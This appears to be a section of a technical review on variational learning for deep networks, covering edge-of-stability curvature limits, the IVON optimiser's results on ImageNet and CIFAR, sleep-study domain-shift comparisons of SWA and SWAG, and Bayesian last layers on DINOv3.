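The expected-loss formula shows which minima have a low noisy loss, but not which ones gradient descent reaches. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) studied the path of training in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*.

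For a quadratic loss in one weight with curvature $c$, an ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the mean weight's distance $m$ from the minimum by $1 - \eta c$, so the loss falls only if $c < 2/\eta$. In deep networks trained with a constant learning rate, the largest curvature tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and stay near it, which researchers call the edge of stability.

Variational gradient descent averages the gradient over $N$ noisy copies of the weights. For one weight, the condition that Ghosh and colleagues derived for the loss to fall on average rearranges to

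$$c < \frac{2}{\eta} \cdot \frac{m^2}{m^2 + \sigma^2/N}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary limit is 20. If the weight is 0.1 from the minimum and the noise is also 0.1, the limit falls to 10 with one noisy copy and 16 with four. Fewer copies therefore push training out of sharp regions more strongly. This effect is separate from the one in the expected-loss formula, which does not depend on the number of copies.

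Ghosh and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer. The largest curvature followed the lower limit closely in the fully connected network and the ResNet. It fell as the noise grew or the number of copies shrank, although too much noise made training diverge. All three networks had lower curvature and higher test accuracy than they did with ordinary gradient descent. The test images were unshifted, so the experiments support the link from noise to flatness but do not test whether flatness helps in new domains.

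On shifted recordings in the sleep study, variational gradient descent scored 0.8 points below MAP for U-Sleep and 2.1 points above MAP for CNN-GRU.

Learning rate and batch size also affected how well training minimised the variational objective. Ghosh and colleagues argued that variational methods may therefore have performed poorly because of unsuitable training settings rather than a flaw in the approach. Earlier mean-field results, including those under domain shift, could be affected by the same problem.

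### Mean weights compared with averaged predictions

An optimiser called IVON makes the comparison possible at a larger scale. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, designed it to learn a mean and a noise width for every weight at about the cost of Adam, a standard optimiser. Each step computes the gradient at one noisy copy of the weights. If the gradient tends to be larger when the noise is positive, the loss curves upwards, which gives an estimate $h$ of the curvature. The noise width is

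$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(h+\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. Sharp directions get little noise and flat ones get more. In the ImageNet experiment, the starting estimate of $h$ was 0.05, which gives a width of about 0.004. A weight with no curvature at all gets a width of 0.125, which is the width of the prior.

Shen, Daheim and colleagues evaluated each network twice, once with the mean weights and once by averaging the predictions of 64 sampled sets of weights. The baseline is ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each entry gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the calibration error, both in per cent.

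| Data and network | SGD | IVON, mean weights | IVON, averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.63 (3.8) | 77.30 (3.5) | 77.46 (2.2) |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61.39 (13.8) | 62.41 (15.0) | 62.68 (1.9) |
| TinyImageNet, PreResNet-110 | 59.39 (17.6) | 60.85 (5.3) | 61.25 (4.9) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.46 (11.3) | 74.51 (15.2) | 75.14 (2.1) |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 74.19 (13.7) | 75.23 (13.6) | 75.81 (3.0) |

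In four of the five rows, the mean weights learned by training with noise account for between 64% and 81% of the accuracy gain. In the fifth, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from averaging predictions. Averaging predictions also accounts for most of the calibration improvement in four of the rows.

All of these test images resemble the training images. The sleep study offers a similar split on shifted data, because SWAG draws its samples around the SWA average. The figures are macro F1 gains in points:

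| Recordings and network | SWA minus MAP | SWAG minus SWA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, U-Sleep | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Familiar, CNN-GRU | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Shifted, U-Sleep | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Shifted, CNN-GRU | +0.1 | +1.6 |

On familiar recordings, averaging weights produced almost all of the gain. On shifted recordings, averaging predictions added more than a point for both networks and accounted for nearly all of CNN-GRU's gain. Training runs varied by several points on the shifted cohorts, so the exact share of the gain from each kind of averaging is uncertain. The ensemble versions showed a similar pattern. MultiSWAG beat MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of several SWA networks, by 0.3 and 1.2 points on shifted recordings and tied with it on familiar ones.

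Weight averaging raised CNN-GRU's accuracy on familiar data by over a percentage point but barely changed its accuracy on shifted data. SWAD's gains on image benchmarks may not carry over to every kind of data.

Whether averaging predictions helps under shift probably depends on the shape of the weight distribution. When no training image uses a weight, IVON leaves that weight's distribution as wide as the prior, and this width made near-exact sampling fail on corrupted images. Predicting with the mean weights avoids this problem, and SWAG largely avoids it too because its distribution is narrow along unused directions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, IVON was the best method at mild corruption but SWAG clearly beat it at severe corruption, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

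Shen, Daheim and colleagues found that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, and they trained their ImageNet network with a different kind of normalisation. This is a practical limit for domain generalisation because standard ResNets use batch normalisation.

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

With pretrained models, the gains from variational training have been smaller and less certain. Shen, Daheim and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, a language model with 440 million parameters, on eight language tasks and evaluated IVON at the mean weights. IVON averaged about 0.3 points more than AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. But the published AdamW scores for the same model match or beat IVON on all eight tasks, though Shen, Daheim and colleagues could not reproduce those scores. With the smaller RoBERTa, IVON's average lead was about 0.1 points.

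Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix, so a distribution over the correction takes little extra memory. Ghosh and colleagues cite improvements of 2.8% in accuracy and 4.6% in calibration from variational training of such corrections in Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They do not say how much of the gains comes from the mean weights and how much from averaging, and the figures do not measure performance under domain shift.

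The most recent evidence on shifted images comes from Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*. They fine-tuned all of DINOv3-Huge, a large image model pretrained without labels, on ImageNet for two epochs with three different last layers: an ordinary one, an existing variational one (VBLL) and their own (IBProbit). IBProbit updates its weight distribution by a formula after each batch and widens it slightly between batches, so that seeing more data does not by itself make it overconfident. The shifted figures below average four ImageNet variants: renditions, sketches, images that earlier models got wrong, and a newly collected test set.

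| Last layer | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.80 | 83.23 |
| VBLL | 88.66 | 83.73 |
| IBProbit | 89.04 | 83.95 |

Both Bayesian layers helped more on shifted data than on ordinary ImageNet images, but the gains were well under a point. On shifted data, the two layers differed by no more than about one standard deviation over five runs.

IBProbit's gain cannot come from averaging at test time, because the weight variance divides all class scores for an image by the same positive number. The predicted label is therefore the one that the mean weights give, as in the two-class last-layer argument. For example, if an image's scores have a variance of 3, they are divided by √(1 + 3) = 2, which lowers confidence but does not change the label. The variance could still have improved accuracy during training, because the gradients that adjust the rest of the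 network pass through the rescaled scores. Marković and colleagues did not test that separately. Comparing training with and without the rescaling, using the same formula for the mean weights, would show whether uncertainty during training improves the features.

The rescaling matters more for detecting unfamiliar images. With frozen DINOv3 features and thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, IBProbit wrongly accepted 0.8% of house-number images, against 2.6% for VBLL and 3.2% for the ordinary layer. On the ImageNet sketches, however, the three layers were about equally accurate, and IBProbit gave the correct labels the lowest probabilities on average, as measured by log-likelihood.
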